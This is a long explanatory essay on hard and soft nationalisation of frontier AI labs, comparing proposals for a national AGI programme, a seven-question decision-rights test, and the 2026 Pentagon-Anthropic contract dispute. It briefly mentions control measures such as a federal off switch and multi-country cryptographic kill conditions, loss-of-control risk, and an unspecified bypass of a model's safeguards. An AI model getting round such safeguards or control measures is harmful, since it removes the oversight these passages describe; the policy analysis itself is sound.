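# Hard and soft nationalisation of an AGI Manhattan Project

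## What hard and soft nationalisation mean, and how to tell them apart

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people, though definitions differ. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost all such work. An "AGI Manhattan Project" is a proposed national programme to build AGI that a government would lead, fund or command. It is named after the secret programme in which the United States built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. The name suggests urgency and scale, but not who would own the laboratories, the machines or the result.

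Private companies do this work today. The most advanced, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. A lab trains a model by processing very large amounts of data on many thousands of specialised chips. The chips and the data centres that house them are together called compute. Training produces model weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. A government that wants control therefore has to think about both the data centres, which are huge and hard to hide, and the weights, which are files a thief can copy.

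In hard nationalisation, the state takes ownership of frontier AI development or commands it directly. Some authors call this total nationalisation. In soft nationalisation, the labs stay in private hands while the state increases its control over them through contracts, shareholdings, rules and pressure.

*IV. The Project*, a chapter of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, gives the best-known account of why a government would want either form of nationalisation. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overturn the military balance within years, so a lead of a few months could decide a war. He doubts that any private company can keep its model weights from Chinese intelligence without the state's help. He thinks it wrong for a chief executive to hold that much power, and he expects commercial rivalry to lead at least some labs to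 neglect safety just when their systems become hardest to control.

The labs have since strengthened the case for state control. In 2026 Anthropic held its Mythos model back from general release and gave it only to selected companies and organisations, because it judged the model's skill at cyberattack dangerous in the wrong hands. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in The Cairo Review, points out that a company that does this has already conceded the main premise of state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. Earlier that year Anthropic had clashed with the Pentagon over its refusal to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Around the same time Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that a government project might be the better way to build AGI, though he thought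 it unlikely on the current path, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

### Two forecasts from 2024

According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), people in Silicon Valley had talked for years about a Manhattan Project for superintelligence before Aschenbrenner's essays brought the idea to a wide audience in June 2024. He predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project under way by 2027 or 2028.

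In August 2024, Cheng and his colleague Katzke at Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI policy, published a reply titled *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng, 2024). They agreed that worries about national security would draw the state in, but did not think this would take the form of a single government-run project. The essay defines total nationalisation, the traditional kind, as a government turning a private industry or organisation into a public asset and taking over full ownership and control. Soft nationalisation covers a wide range of policy levers that a government can use to increase its control over the direction, impact and applications of a private industry or organisation. These levers may allow it to reach its main goals without taking full ownership.

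The two forecasts are more similar than their labels imply. Aschenbrenner wrote that his project need not involve literal nationalisation, and that the labs might have roughly the same relationship with the Department of Defense as Boeing or Lockheed Martin, although Cheng and Katzke read him as predicting that the government would consolidate and nationalise frontier research. The forecasts still differ on how the work would be organised. Aschenbrenner expected the leading labs to merge into one national effort, with the core researchers at a secure site, while Cheng and Katzke expected separate companies under controls that tighten step by step. Either arrangement could leave the labs with private shareholders, so state ownership is not a reliable way to distinguish them.

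### The thirteen groups of levers

Cheng and Katzke sorted the levers into thirteen groups under four headings. Most groups range from measures that many regulated industries already face to measures that would put officials in charge.

| Heading | Group | A mild measure | A severe measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management and governance | Oversight | Monitoring of key data from the lab | Permanent government liaisons inside the lab |
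| | Management | Official advisers to the leadership | Government choice of executives |
| | Joint projects | One-off contracts | Merger of lab teams into a federal agency |
| Operational control | Development | Reports on large training runs | A ban on training above a set size |
| | Customers | Disclosure of major customers | A state agency as sole distributor |
| | Uses | Reports on uses and misuse | A state agency that settles every use |
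| | Compute | Reports on chips and clusters | State ownership of major clusters |
| Security and containment | Personnel | Security clearances | Government employment, at the extreme by conscription |
| | Research and information | Secrecy for selected research | Government ownership of intellectual property |
| | Cybersecurity | Reports on security incidents | Mandatory practices and government audits |
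| | Containment | Isolated environments for testing | A federal off switch for running systems |
| Finance | Shareholding | A minority stake of 10 to 25% | Purchase of the whole company |
| | Profits and tax | Limits on moving profits abroad | Capped returns or compulsory profit-sharing |

The right-hand column shows a problem with the term "soft nationalisation". Using only the levers listed there, a government could buy a lab outright, hire its staff, take over its data centres and fold its teams into a federal agency, and nobody would call the outcome soft. Cheng and Katzke accept that their spectrum ends in something like government ownership. They use the term for a process, the stepwise growth of state control, so it doesn't indicate how far that process has gone in a given case.

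### A test from decision rights

An article in The Cairo Review suggests replacing the word "nationalisation" with more exact questions about who has custody of a model, who may release it, who gets access to it and who has the final say. These questions are about decision rights, and a decision right is the power to settle a given question. A simple way to find out who holds one is to imagine that the company and the government disagree, and work out whose answer stands. Seven questions cover most of what matters in a frontier lab.

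1. Who owns the equity? Shareholders are entitled to the profits and normally choose the board. Through the board they also decide whatever no law or contract has assigned to somebody else. The UN Statistics Division, in a draft of its standard for national accounts, treats shareholders as a corporation's ultimate controllers.
2. Who employs the researchers? An employer can assign people to a project or dismiss them. A state that only grants security clearances can keep a person off secret work but cannot put anyone on it.
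3. Who holds the weights? Since a copy of the weights is a copy of the model, the holder can run the model against the other side's wishes.
4. Who allocates compute? Whoever does can slow or stop a lab's work without touching the company itself.
5. Who approves training runs? This power takes effect before a dangerous model exists, which makes it stronger than any power over finished products.
6. Who decides release? The public is only one possible recipient. In June 2026 there were reports that the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, while Anthropic still kept the model from the public.
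7. Can the firm refuse or leave? A company that can turn down a government's request has a customer. A company that cannot has something closer to a commander.

The answers sort most cases into three kinds. If the firm makes the final decisions about its own work, under rules that bind every comparable company, the state is only regulating it. If private owners keep the equity but the state makes the final decisions on weights, compute, training or release, and the firm cannot withdraw, "soft nationalisation" is a fair description. If the state owns the lab, or controls practically all of these matters regardless of who owns the shares, it is hard nationalisation.

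Many ordinary regulators can refuse permission, but nationalisation differs in how much discretion officials have. A drug company needs official approval before it sells a new medicine, yet hardly anyone considers the pharmaceutical industry nationalised. Under ordinary licensing, the law sets out conditions, a firm that meets them can expect approval, and a court can hear its complaint if an official refuses without good grounds. The state has the last word when officials may refuse for reasons of their own or change the conditions from case to case.

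At the end of November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that the government have authority to block training or releases, according to an Axios story reprinted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). This was the most prominent proposal of late 2026. A law that tied such blocks to published safety conditions would be strict regulation. A law that let an official stop any training run or release on national security grounds would change the answers to two of the seven questions from the companies to the state. Congress had passed neither law when Amodei wrote, and the companies still made these decisions.

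### Four simple cases

The table answers the seven questions for four kinds of organisation, each imagined as a frontier AI developer. The entries describe typical arrangements, and a real contract or share agreement could differ.

| Question | Ordinary regulated firm | Defence contractor | Firm with a government veto share | State laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the equity? | Private investors | Private investors | Private investors, apart from one special state share | The state |
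| Who employs the researchers? | The firm | The firm, with state clearance for secret work | The firm | The state, or an operator it hires |
| Who holds the weights? | The firm | The firm for commercial models; the state may hold those it commissioned | The firm, though the state may be able to block a transfer | The state |
| Who allocates compute? | The firm | The firm, subject to contract terms | The firm, unless the veto covers it | The state |
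| Who approves training runs? | The firm, within general rules | The firm for its own models, the state for those it pays for | The firm, unless the veto covers it | The state |
| Who decides release? | The firm, once it meets the rules | The state for commissioned models, the firm for the rest | The firm, unless the veto covers it | The state |
| Can the firm refuse or leave? | Yes, by dropping the product | Yes, by declining the next contract | It can refuse orders but cannot override a veto | No |

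Many answers in the contractor's column are divided, as they are in the defence industry. Boeing may sell stealth fighters only to the government, as Aschenbrenner notes in Situational Awareness, but it develops and sells civil airliners as it likes. A frontier lab could likewise be a contractor for one model and an ordinary firm for another. Aschenbrenner also gives the stricter precedent of nuclear weapons, where private companies help make the components but the state never lets them possess a finished weapon. The state's control there rests mostly on its custody of the finished weapons, which it can keep without owning shares in the suppliers.

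A veto share, often called a golden share, lets a government block named decisions without owning a majority. Some people want governments to hold such shares in AI companies and use the veto when public safety is at risk, as Kim notes in *Why we need a TVA for AI*. Formally, the holder can only block decisions, but blocking a decision can amount to ordering the opposite. Adam Thierer, a critic of government involvement who writes for a free-market think tank, recounts in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) how the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to prevent the closure of an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A veto on retiring a model or ending a contract could similarly force a lab to continue with either, so the list of decisions the share covers matters far more than the share's size.

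### How much the term should cover

Readers of Cheng and Katzke's essay soon questioned how broadly it used the term "soft nationalisation". One objected that several levers on its list, including government contracts and some forms of oversight, do not amount to soft nationalisation. This reader noted that most American industries are subject to a good deal of regulation, and that many policies fall between leaving an industry alone and softly nationalising it. The reader added that people who would accept some monitoring of AI labs might turn against it if they heard it described as a kind of nationalisation. Another reader wanted the essay to relate the new term to existing ones, such as industrial policy and regulation, because otherwise it might confuse more than it clarified.

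The authors largely conceded the point. They agreed that the label fits many of the individual levers badly, especially monitoring and oversight, and explained that they had been trying to find one name for a spectrum. The term still has some merit, because naming the middle ground makes it harder to assume that companies will be left alone to make decisions of enormous consequence. A third reader remarked that people had assumed this because debate had long treated full nationalisation and full autonomy as the only options.

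Since then, the word has come to be used more widely and more loosely. Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, uses "hard" to mean outright government ownership and "soft" to mean equity stakes or profit-sharing partnerships. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, uses a much broader definition. He counts equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government purchasing, export controls, the allocation of compute, public wealth funds and national-security vetoes as the beginnings of nationalisation, and concludes that the nationalisation of AI has already begun. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, and Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, write of nationalizing the companies themselves, without specifying "hard" or "soft". Readers who see the word in a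 headline therefore can't tell which meaning the writer intends.

The decision-rights test mostly supports the first objector. A contract that a lab is free to decline does not change any of the seven answers. Neither does a duty to report, although reports may later give officials grounds to ask for more. Kalash's definition fails for the same reason. It covers both subsidies and national-security vetoes, which affect a company very differently, so the term distinguishes little.

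In early 2026 the Department of Defense threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 US law that lets the president make companies put government orders first, against Anthropic. *Fortune*'s AI editor, quoted in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, thought this would have been a sort of soft nationalisation of Anthropic's production. That use of the phrase is defensible, because the order would have changed the seventh answer, on whether the company can refuse, from yes to no. Losing the ability to refuse changes a supplier's position even if the work and the fee stay the same.

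### Ownership without control, and control without ownership

The second dispute is more fundamental, because it is about whether ownership is the right thing to look at. In the discussion that followed the essay, Cheng argued that owning frontier AI and controlling it are separate matters, and that the US government probably wants control only over cyber operations, weapons and China's access to the technology. It could firmly control all of these while owning little or none of the labs and leaving most commercial uses alone. If so, it is not obvious that ownership would add enough to justify the legal and political trouble of acquiring it.

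Cheng was answering a sceptical reader, who had objected that the essay's case against total nationalisation treats AI as a normal technology. The reader thought that if officials came to believe superintelligence would decide the fate of a civilisation, they would find a way past the obstacles, and the result would be full nationalisation or its practical equivalent. How likely that is depends on how alarmed governments become. But the second possibility is compatible with Cheng's point, since a state might achieve the practical result of nationalisation without the formal act.

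In October 2015 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) had to decide whether government control alone made England's housing associations public bodies. These mostly non-profit landlords provide much of the country's social housing. The state had not bought them, but a 2008 act had given the government a say over their sales of social housing, power to direct what they did with the proceeds and powers over their management, as Public Finance reported in *Housing associations classified as public bodies*. The ONS judged that these powers amounted to government control under European accounting rules, so it moved the associations from the private to the public sector in the national accounts. The change, backdated to 2008, added an estimated £60 billion to the national debt.

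Greg Clark, the minister responsible, insisted that the decision to reclassify housing associations was purely statistical and "does not nationalise housing associations", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Reclassification of housing associations makes no material change*. Ministers then began removing the powers that had led to the reclassification. In *ONS reclassification of the housing association sector*, a letter from the regulator to the associations, Ashby (2017) announced that new regulations had removed the last element of public control and that the associations were private bodies again as of 16 November 2017. No shares changed hands when the associations entered the public sector or when they left it.

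The case is only suggestive for AI. The ONS was deciding whose debts to count, which is a narrower question than who governs a technology. Most housing associations also have no investors expecting a profit, so the ruling is little evidence about a lab whose shareholders keep their profits. Still, it is an official finding that rights of consent and direction can be enough for public control. A government would have much the same control over an AI lab if the lab needed its consent to sell model weights and it could intervene in how the lab was run.

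China is a looser example of soft nationalisation. An article in The Cairo Review describes how Beijing can steer private labs through party channels, model registration, government purchasing and compute allocation. Because Beijing can make a lab serve national purposes in these ways, it has less need to take the lab over.

Ownership can also come without control. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5% stake. Kalash would keep any such stake passive. A separate public fund would hold the shares, with its votes capped or suspended, and the state would gain no special power over what the models produce. The public would receive part of the profits, but the other six answers in the test would not change. Thierer would call this soft nationalisation, while Cheng's argument suggests that it is barely control at all. By the test, Cheng is closer to right, as long as the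 stake stays passive.

But his argument has a weak point. A state with a list of specific powers controls only what is on the list, and the owner decides any question that nobody foresaw. That may matter little for housing, where the questions change slowly. In frontier AI, a new model can do things for which no rule yet exists. A government that expects many such surprises has a reason, which it would lack in a slower field, to want ownership or at least a very broad power of command.

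### Where the test leaves a grey area

The seven questions work well when the answers are written down, but in 2026 much of the relationship between Washington and the labs was unwritten. The clearest example is Fable 5, a version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model intended for the general public. The US government had access to it restricted for a time because it believed that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic held that the problem was limited and did not justify so broad a measure. The contributor to The Cairo Review could not establish who had the authority to decide. Anthropic, intelligence agencies, White House officials and Amazon's cloud business, which reportedly raised the alarm, seem to have improvised a procedure. For those weeks it was unsettled who decides release, so any classification of Anthropic would have been uncertain too.

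The cloud company's part in the affair points to a gap in the test, which treats each right as belonging to either the lab or the state. A lab that rents its compute depends on its cloud provider, so a government can get its way by putting pressure on the provider.

It is also hard to judge whether a lab can refuse the government. An executive order of June 2026 rejected compulsory licensing and set up a voluntary arrangement under which labs can give the government access to new models before release. Several AI executives nevertheless reportedly believe that the government expects early access and regular consultation. A lab in that position is legally free to refuse, but whether it would dare to is a matter of judgement, particularly if it also needs the government's help with chips, power and permits. Such dependence grows gradually, so there is no clear point at which a voluntary arrangement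 stops being voluntary.

Counting the state's powers doesn't settle whether nationalisation is hard or soft, because some powers give more control than others. A state with the final say over training and compute has more control than one with clearance powers, a board seat and a tenth of the shares. Aschenbrenner allows that his proposed project might remain nominally private, with the labs as partners in a joint venture. But he also wants researchers to work under constant monitoring in secure facilities, with limits on their freedom to leave, and a government chain of command over the most powerful systems. This would be soft nationalisation by the equity question but hard by most of the other questions, since private shareholders would own the company without making its important decisions.

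## What proposals for a national AGI programme ask for

Aschenbrenner is clear about his project's purpose but vague about its organisation. In Situational Awareness, he imagines a joint venture between the big cloud companies, the labs and the government. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, the core team would have a few hundred researchers, and the labs would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). He also suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, because the wartime Manhattan Project was kept secret even from the vice president.

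His comparison with Boeing holds for ownership but little else, because Boeing can decline a contract, while the labs in this account could not realistically stay out. In a footnote he still calls the plan "unprecedentedly privatized", because he is comparing it with nuclear weapons.

Aschenbrenner expects state command to be temporary. Once the initial danger had passed, companies would develop civilian uses privately, while the government kept control of military ones. He does not say who would declare the danger over, so it is unclear how long companies would have to wait. He would also like allies to join under something like the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb. He presents this more as a forecast than as a design he would defend in detail.

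### What the Manhattan name covers

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first (The Washington Times, 2024). This was the top of the Commission's 32 recommendations, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

The proposed means were much more modest than the name "Manhattan Project" suggests. *Questions unasked and unanswered*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, quotes the proposal. Congress would give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", and the funding for it, for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the Pentagon's top priority rating, which puts an order ahead of a supplier's other work.

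Neither measure would give the government shares, a laboratory or custody of anyone's weights. A lab could turn down a multiyear contract. The priority rating would mostly bind the companies that make chips and electrical equipment, and would help labs waiting for that equipment. This is procurement by the decision-rights test. It would become soft nationalisation only if officials counted the labs' own models among the rated items, which would take away a lab's right to refuse. The newsletter's author thought the passage read like an insertion because its prose differs from the rest of the Commission's report. Style is weak evidence of that, but an insertion might explain why the proposal has such a grand title and such ordinary measures.

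In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) define a "US National Project" by its purpose, which is for the US government to race to build AI far more capable than human experts and to try to gain sole control over AI development worldwide. The government could nationalise the existing developers, set up its own laboratory or partner with companies. It might also put all frontier work in one place or back a single champion. Barnett and Scher say a partnership meant only to keep America's lead could turn into full nationalisation once the government wanted a decisive military advantage. The scenario therefore settles very few of the seven questions, though it does specify that the state's control over domestic AI keeps growing.

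Neither author recommends a national project, but they study it because they think the US government is likely to try it. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably end in human extinction, and they would prefer an international halt. They rate the project's risks of war, lasting authoritarian rule and loss of control of the AI as high, and only the risk of misuse by outsiders as low. They see one advantage in centralisation, since a government that later decided to stop would have fewer developers to deal with.

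### Who would run the project, and who would pay

*America's Superintelligence Project*, by Jeremie and Edouard Harris, covers administration in more detail than most proposals. The Harrises interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence officers and constitutional lawyers. They concluded that if one department had to oversee a national project, it would probably be the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, large infrastructure and nuclear security. But most of the energy, defence and security specialists they asked, including some inside government, thought the government would run such a project poorly day to day. The Harrises would therefore limit officials to general supervision and close monitoring of security, control of the AI, and the chain of command. The frontier labs would build the AI in a public-private partnership.

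Cost supports the same conclusion. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, estimate that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each took about 0.4% of US economic output a year, which would be $100 billion today. The Harrises, writing in April 2025, expected the largest cloud companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure that year, most of it for AI. A programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would thus have had about a third of what those companies were expected to spend. The Harrises think that Congress would fund the whole project only after incidents so alarming that it would be too late to build it securely.

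The project has to keep its private investors, who will stay only if they can expect a return. Under the Harrises' scheme, the project would sell the models it could sell securely and pass the profits to the original investors, perhaps in proportion to what each lab was worth when the labs merged. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI, which investors have little reason to fund. The Harrises want Congress to provide this funding as "no-year" money, which does not expire at the end of a fiscal year, so that a budget dispute cannot freeze the work.

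This is soft nationalisation in terms of equity and daily operation, but the division of labour may be hard to maintain, because the department supervising the labs would also help choose what they build. The Harrises also want officials to have direct lines to technical researchers that bypass lab executives. They think the project must include offensive operations against rival AI programmes from the first day, and that intelligence about those rivals should help determine which capabilities it develops.

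Chessen, a former diplomat, and Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, object to the Manhattan model because it was secret, military and aimed at a single product. They prefer Apollo, which was public and civilian. Much of their programme aims to spread AI through society, through AI education, advice services for small businesses modelled on the agricultural extension offices that advise farmers, and applications in schooling, health care and cyber defence. The government would also fund safety research, technical approaches that companies neglect, a national store of data and a large expansion of electricity supply. It would use diplomacy to avoid a militarised race with China.

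Almost all of this would leave the seven answers unchanged. Chessen and Martell do not say who would own an AGI or decide on its release. They use Apollo as a model of openness and breadth of purpose, so the name does not settle either question. NASA, a government agency, directed the moon programme, and copying its organisation faithfully would put the state in charge of far more than their list requires.

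### Sharing the project with allies

Allies could share the cost with American companies and taxpayers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, allied governments and private firms. Likely members include Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The partners would commit in advance to buying the next generation of AI chips, build one large cluster with them and train a single frontier model as a pilot. If the pilot went well, they would repeat it on a larger scale with each new generation of chips, and eventually absorb the remaining private and national projects.

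Belfield's model for the politics is the Joint Strike Fighter, the combat aircraft that the United States developed with allied money and allied subcontractors. Allies would get access and be consulted, but the computing clusters would be in the United States, under American security, and the US government would make the final decisions. Belfield considers full nationalisation very unlikely. Buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would meet strong legal and political resistance. Technology companies also make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, so a government that shut them out of the profits from AI could cause a stock market crash.

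Under Belfield's proposal, companies would formally remain free to leave the partnership, and private frontier training would not be banned. But chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and at some point perhaps to nobody else until the next generation of chips arrived. A company that left at that stage could still build smaller models, but not frontier ones. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) outlines a blunter approach, in which the president might use the Defense Production Act to compel companies to accept contracts and to direct the supply of compute. This could amount to a ban on frontier training outside a government project. Under both schemes, shareholders would keep their shares, but the state would gain the power to decide who can train frontier models.

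Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five of them, including safety and legitimacy, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, and simply counting them understates the importance of feasibility, because the allied project has its other advantages only if the partnership can be formed.

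### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes a model in which one or more corporations develop AGI, investors around the world can buy shares in them, and governments regulate them. He thinks today's industry already roughly fits this model, so part of his advice is that governments should avoid nationalisation, which would take them further from it.

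His fullest example is AGI Corp, a single publicly traded American company that may buy up its competitors with the government's approval. Foreign governments can also invest, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Shares carry one, ten or a thousand votes, and the company might reserve those with more votes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. The US government could still block an unsafe product, suspend development until the company met safety standards, and insist on vetting its staff. But it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell.

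A later government could break such promises, so Bostrom adds safeguards to deter a seizure. Treaties could protect foreign investors. Holding companies abroad could own some of the intellectual property, and some data centres and even model weights could be kept overseas. Each of *M* countries would also hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the American data centres, which would run only while at least *N* messages arrived. With nine countries and a threshold of four, for example, at least six countries would have to stop sending messages to shut the data centres down.

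Part of Bostrom's case is about fairness. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so a national project would exclude the other 95.8% from ownership and influence. Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to compare the two models. It measures inequality from 0, when everybody holds the same amount, to 1, when one person holds everything. If all Americans shared a national project equally and nobody else had a share, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership worldwide.

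That gap is narrow, and his figure for stocks is rough. It also measures shares rather than votes. If one AGI Corp share in a hundred carried a thousand votes and the others carried one each, the holders of that 1% would cast about 91% of the votes. Bostrom's figures therefore give stronger support to his claim about who would profit than to his claim about who would have influence.

His other grounds for resisting nationalisation are practical:

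- Courts and investors already understand property rights and company law, while a new state project would have to build its rules under pressure.
- Influential people at home and abroad would own shares, so they would have a personal reason to defend the company's independence.
- The company and the government could each obstruct the other, which Bostrom thinks would make an extreme concentration of power less likely than in a project run by the security services.
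- Private investors would pay, so the state would not have to find enormous sums.
- Rival countries could share in the profits, which might make them somewhat less desperate to win. Bostrom accepts that at present it would not persuade them to give up their own projects.

He acknowledges that the model may not hold. An AGI company would employ few people for its size, might be blamed for mass unemployment and could earn vast profits, which would make it a more tempting target than a defence contractor. Ordinary regulation would also be too slow if AI advanced very quickly. In that case he would accept government representatives inside the company, a permanent oversight board or a public-private partnership, though he concedes that some versions could amount to soft nationalisation.

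Storing weights in another country so that a government cannot seize them also conflicts directly with security, because the government must then trust that country to guard them. Belfield would keep the clusters in the United States for this kind of reason. Bostrom would spread data centres abroad only as far as security permits, which might not be very far for the most powerful models.

### Rejection and expropriation in 2026

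By mid-2026 the argument had moved from think tanks into everyday politics. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. In early June, President Trump said his team would look into an ownership stake for the public (Buntz, 2026, *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*).

Thierer's article for the R Street Institute appeared days later and rejected both hard and soft nationalisation. He argues that once the government co-owns AI systems, officials have to decide which firms deserve support and which technical solutions to develop. He thinks competing companies work this out better by trial and error. He would address public concerns through broad taxes or generally applicable regulations, which would leave all seven decisions with the companies. His argument is stronger against state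 ownership of a commercial developer than against a scheme like the Harrises', in which private labs still do the research and the state pays for security.

In a column at the end of October, Ackerman called for nationalising the AI companies, and some readers thought he meant a bailout. Ackerman (2026) replied three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, that the owners should get nothing. A reader had told him that France paid industry huge sums when it nationalised companies in the 1980s, and he rejected that model. He sees this as a question of sovereignty, in which the public has to prevail over a few very rich men who hold a weapon of mass destruction.

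Ackerman proposes using the Defense Production Act, which is better suited to compelling contracts than to transferring shares. It might therefore give the state control of the labs while leaving the owners with their stock. Taking the stock without payment would also conflict with the constitutional requirement of just compensation.

### The proposals compared

Aschenbrenner and Ackerman both put advanced AI in the same class as weapons of mass destruction, but Aschenbrenner would keep the shareholders and Ackerman would give them nothing. The Manhattan name doesn't show what form a project would take either. Aschenbrenner used it for a project under state command, and the Commission used it for a programme of contracts. Barnett and Scher think people might use the name for a national project whether the state owned the labs or only hired them.

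The source of a project's funding is a somewhat better guide to whether private investors get a stake. The Harrises, Belfield and Bostrom all rely on private investors, so they leave those investors with shares or profits. Aschenbrenner is an exception because he expects Congress to spend trillions but still leaves room for private owners.

| Proposal | Owner | Operator | Funding | Who decides release | Form |
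|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Private firms in a joint venture with the state | Merged labs at a secure site | Congress, with private partners | The state at first; firms later, for civilian uses | Mixed: private shares, state command |
| US-China Commission | Private firms | The firms, under contract | Congress | The firms, unless a contract says otherwise | Soft at most |
| *America's Superintelligence Project* | Private investors | Frontier labs, with a department supervising | Investors for capabilities, the state for security and oversight | The project, under government supervision | Soft, with some harder features |
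| Chessen and Martell | Left open | A civilian national programme | Federal money alongside private investment | Left open | Soft at most |
| Belfield | A partnership of states and firms | The partnership and its contractors | The US, allies and investors | The US government, after consulting the others | Soft, and harder once it has first claim on chips |
| Barnett and Scher | The state or private firms | A state laboratory, merged labs or one champion | Depends on the form | Increasingly the US government | Hard, soft or one after the other |
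| Bostrom | Shareholders worldwide | One or more corporations | Private investors | The corporation, unless the government blocks it | Neither in the basic model, soft in some variants |
| Thierer, R Street Institute | Private firms | The firms | Private investors | The firms, within general rules | Neither |
| Ackerman | The public | Whoever the state appoints | No payment to the present owners | The state, as owner | Hard |

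## Soft nationalisation through contracts, priority orders and equity stakes

Under most published proposals, the labs' shareholders would remain in place and the state would exert influence as a customer or part-owner. Either role gives it little control at first, because a company can turn down a first contract and a shareholder with a few per cent of the votes rarely decides anything. But a customer as large as the Pentagon can gain considerable control over time. Its 2026 dispute with Anthropic showed how this happens and where that control stopped.

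### How a customer gains control

Soft nationalisation usually starts with a development contract, under which the state pays a lab to build or adapt a model for official use. Such a contract gives officials a say only over what they buy. In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). OpenAI, Google and xAI won agreements with the same ceiling that summer.

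Deployment on classified networks goes further, because the lab can no longer see how its model is used. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret facility clearance. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security work. Once a model was running on military systems, Anthropic could not read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The state in effect held a working copy, although it relied on Anthropic for new versions.

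The lab still has its terms of use. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, noted that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop both limits and accept "all lawful uses".

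If the two sides cannot agree on terms, the government may be able to issue a priority order, which the company cannot decline.

Labs and the military also come to depend on each other. The Cairo Review describes a late stage of state involvement in which labs run classified development projects, rely on defence and intelligence purchasing, and get priority access to chips and electricity. A lab organised around those benefits would find it hard to leave. The military, in turn, used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after talks with Anthropic had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cites CNBC. In September the department was about to finish moving its classified AI work to other suppliers, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The switch therefore took roughly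 seven months, and a lab whose customer can replace it that quickly has bargaining power only for a short time.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act (DPA) contains several separate powers, and only some of them involve compulsion:

- **Priorities.** The president can require a company to accept a defence order and fill it before its other orders. The company gets legal protection against customers whose deliveries it delays. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.
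- **Allocation.** The president can direct where materials, services and facilities go, which could include chips or time in a data centre. To control the general civilian market for a material, he must first find that it is scarce and essential to national defence.
- **Production support.** The government can make loans, promise to buy future output and install equipment in private plants.
- **Voluntary agreements.** Competitors can coordinate under government supervision, with a defence against antitrust claims. Labs might use this to share information about attacks on their systems.

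The act also lets officials collect information from industry. President Biden used this power in his 2023 order to set reporting rules for large models. The act does not let the state take ownership of a company.

The powers over priorities, allocation and production support lapse unless Congress renews them. The 2018 renewal ran only to 30 September 2025, so any later order under these powers needs a further extension. It is unconfirmed whether one was in force in early December 2026. The provisions on voluntary agreements and on legal protection for companies have no end date.

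Applying a priority order to chips is fairly simple, because the government wants the same chips that everyone else buys. An order for an AI model "without restrictions" is more ambiguous. It might mean the existing model under a contract that bans no uses. Federal rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, so the dispute would depend on whether a usage policy is one of those terms. Government lawyers could argue that the Defense Production Act lets the president require performance from anyone he finds capable of it, and that a supplier cannot use its own terms to avoid a law meant for emergencies.

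Alternatively, the government might want a new model, trained to comply with requests the existing one declines. That case would be harder to win, because the same rules let suppliers reject orders for things they do not supply, and a lab could also argue that forcing it to retrain a model to respond differently is compelled speech. In Anthropic's case, the milder demand would have covered most of what the Pentagon asked for, because the two limits were in the contract. The difference still matters, because government lawyers later also relied on how Anthropic trains Claude.

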